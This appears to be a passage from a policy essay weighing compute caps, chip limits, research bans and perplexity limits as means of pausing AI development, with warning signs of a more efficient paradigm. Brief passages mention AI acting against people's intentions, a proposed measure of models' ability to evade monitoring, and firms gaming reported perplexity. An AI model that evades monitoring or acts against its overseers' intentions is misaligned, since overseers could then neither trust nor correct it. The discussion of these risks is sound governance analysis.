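The coalition would track new chips but would not destroy old ones, so the overhang would remain during the pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly with the chips it had, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had shut down the chips and their supply chain. They accept this risk to keep the benefits of current AI. They would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving safety problems and a globally monitored project to develop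 AI from then on. That could avoid a sudden jump at the end of the pause, but not if the agreement collapsed.

### How a cap loses force

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower it:

cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ (yearly gain)^*t*

The table applies this to several estimates of the yearly gain. Forethought calculated the 1.9-fold rate for training runs of a fixed size. The last column is based on one RTX 4090 performing 10²⁰ FLOP a month.

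| Yearly gain | Cap needed after 5 years (FLOP) | Years until a run at 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 | Years until a month on one RTX 4090 matches today's 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10²³ | 14 | 20 |
| 1.9-fold | 4 × 10²² | 10 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 10¹⁹ | 3 | 4 |

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, regulators would have to ban training runs that one gaming card could finish in two days. An earlier plan, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower its limit on computation to make up for better algorithms, but the agency would have to watch more machines each time it did so.

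Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at that rate. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research instead.

### Gaming cards and the 16-chip limit

At 16-bit precision, 16 H100s have the same peak speed as about 96 RTX 4090s, 75 RTX 5090s or 630 RTX 3060s. Either the 4090s or the 5090s would cost about $150,000 at launch prices, while Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at $500,000. Measured by memory, the 16-H100 limit equals only 53 RTX 4090s or 40 RTX 5090s. An ordinary gamer is far below the limit on either measure, but someone with a room full of consumer cards could exceed it if the coalition counted those cards.

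The coalition might not count gaming cards at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could count only certain chips as "AI chips," as American export controls do. It also warns that many small groups of chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. One remedy it favors is to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group. The chips could still send and receive text, but not the updates needed for training. Inspectors could install these limits in a data center, but they could not do so in millions of homes.

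For language models, the limit on chips helps enforce the cap on training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need only 110 days to perform the 6 × 10²² FLOP in the brain-based training estimate. That run would legally require approval, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it. Byrnes's guesses for a brain-like AI are lower, between about 2.5 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²² FLOP. The same chips could finish such a run in five days to five weeks, and a run at the low end would not need approval.

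### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a new paradigm needed far less computation. They would therefore ban some research directly, and extend the ban to other kinds of AI if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

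Limits on chips alone would not stop algorithmic progress, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. A new paradigm might also come from people outside the group Scher and colleagues have in mind, such as neuroscientists working with small simulations. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the dangerous work as researchers playing with toy models and publishing the results online, and thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this that discussing regulation is a waste of time.

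Byrnes also sees a risk in campaigns that focus on language models. Researchers who want to replace these models can tell campaigners that they dislike the models too, and present their own work as safer or easier to control. A pause on large training runs might also push more researchers toward methods that need fewer chips.

### Whether a cap would last

Forethought is more optimistic about caps. If most past gains came from algorithms that work better at larger scales, threefold a year is too high an estimate for developers who can't increase their training compute. A hard cap would then stay effective longer than Scher and colleagues expect, and governments would have less need to ban research. In the table above, matching Grok 4 would take about ten years at 1.9-fold a year, instead of about six at threefold. Even 1.9-fold may be too high, because most of the gain behind it came from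 the switch to the Transformer, which developers have already made.

The same evidence counts against slowing algorithmic research while training runs keep growing. Forethought discusses *AI 2040*, a plan to raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while holding back algorithmic progress. Larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built version would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

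Byrnes expects a cap to fail even if Forethought is right about language models. If a new paradigm put advanced AI within reach of tens of thousands of groups, knowing what every large data center was doing would help only marginally. If one RTX 4090 could run it, he thinks nothing short of totalitarian surveillance could control it. When he wrote this in January 2023, people had apparently bought 130,000 of those cards.

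The two positions are compatible, because Forethought's evidence comes from language models and Byrnes predicts that something else will replace them. A cap on computing power usefully limits the systems that companies are building now, but offers little protection against a much more efficient algorithm. It might still delay that algorithm if finding it requires help from larger language models, which Byrnes doubts.

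### Limiting capability instead of computation

Regulators could avoid constantly lowering a compute cap by limiting what models can do. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity comes from the loss after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text:

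loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and lower perplexity is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. Developers would promise not to cross a shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone.

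Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In 2023, Altman worried that going slowly would let chips pile up. A shared limit on capability has the same drawback, since companies could keep buying chips while they waited below it.

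A perplexity limit deals with better algorithms more directly than a compute cap, because it would still apply to a model that reached the limit with a hundredth of the usual computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

But perplexity measures only pretraining, and much recent progress came afterward, from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this problem on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5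 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a constant perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Lorica (2026), summarizing Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. That would create an algorithmic overhang among the companies that had agreed to the limit.

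Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. First, companies could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Second, companies could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions.

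Even honestly reported perplexity figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Regulators could correct for this kind of difference, as Ivanov did.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly support a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules, but consider it weaker than other proposals.

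### Would a small newcomer show up?

A brain-like AI might have no meaningful perplexity, because it might not learn by predicting text. It might also score badly and still be dangerous, since people can do original science without being good at guessing the next word of a random web page. Kaplan's test of overall capability would do better, because it would apply to any system that could attempt the tasks. But a startup or university group that had never joined the agreement would have no duty to run it.

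Other proposals would also miss a small newcomer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three measurements, all inside existing labs: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for language models, but it would overlook a newcomer with 16 H100s.

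Limits on overall capability would still matter after the discovery. They could restrain the large companies, which would have by far the most copies of the AI if they adopted the new algorithm. These limits would not stop a small group from causing harm with a less capable system.

### Warning signs

One possible sign of such an algorithm is a model that performs much better than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI combines a capability index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress comes from better software, and the same data could reveal outliers. The top of Scher's 2025 forecast range was a 200-fold reduction in the training compute needed to match a model one year later. A model that matched year-old leaders with a thousandth of their compute would therefore be a surprise, unless its makers had distilled it from a larger model.

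Small models that match large ones on familiar benchmarks are weaker evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, is an ordinary language model that nearly matched far larger ones by reasoning at great length. Private tasks written after the model's training would give a more convincing result, if both models were allowed the same amount of reasoning.

Learning from far less data would be a more direct sign of a new paradigm. Current models train on around 15 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times Cannell's figure of 10 billion for a human lifetime. A system that learned to reason as well as a current model from 10 billion tokens, without using text written by other models, would have closed that gap.

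Another test is whether an AI can learn to operate many different robots, with no special training for any of them. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project to make it possible. He expects AI from the new paradigm to be able to do the same.

Researchers could also look for a better scaling exponent before a system does anything impressive. According to Forethought's account of the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP. An RTX 4090 can perform 10¹⁷ FLOP in about 25 minutes, so a hobbyist could check a new method's advantage over a modern Transformer if it grew that quickly. Both methods would have to be tuned equally carefully, since a badly tuned Transformer would make almost any rival look good.

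Watching for these small-scale signs would produce false alarms, because results that hold in toy models often fail in larger ones. But if Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow the first impressive result within two years, waiting for that result would leave little time to respond. The researchers Byrnes worries about mostly publish their papers and code, so other people can repeat their experiments. If a group with promising results suddenly stopped publishing, that would be another reason to look more closely.
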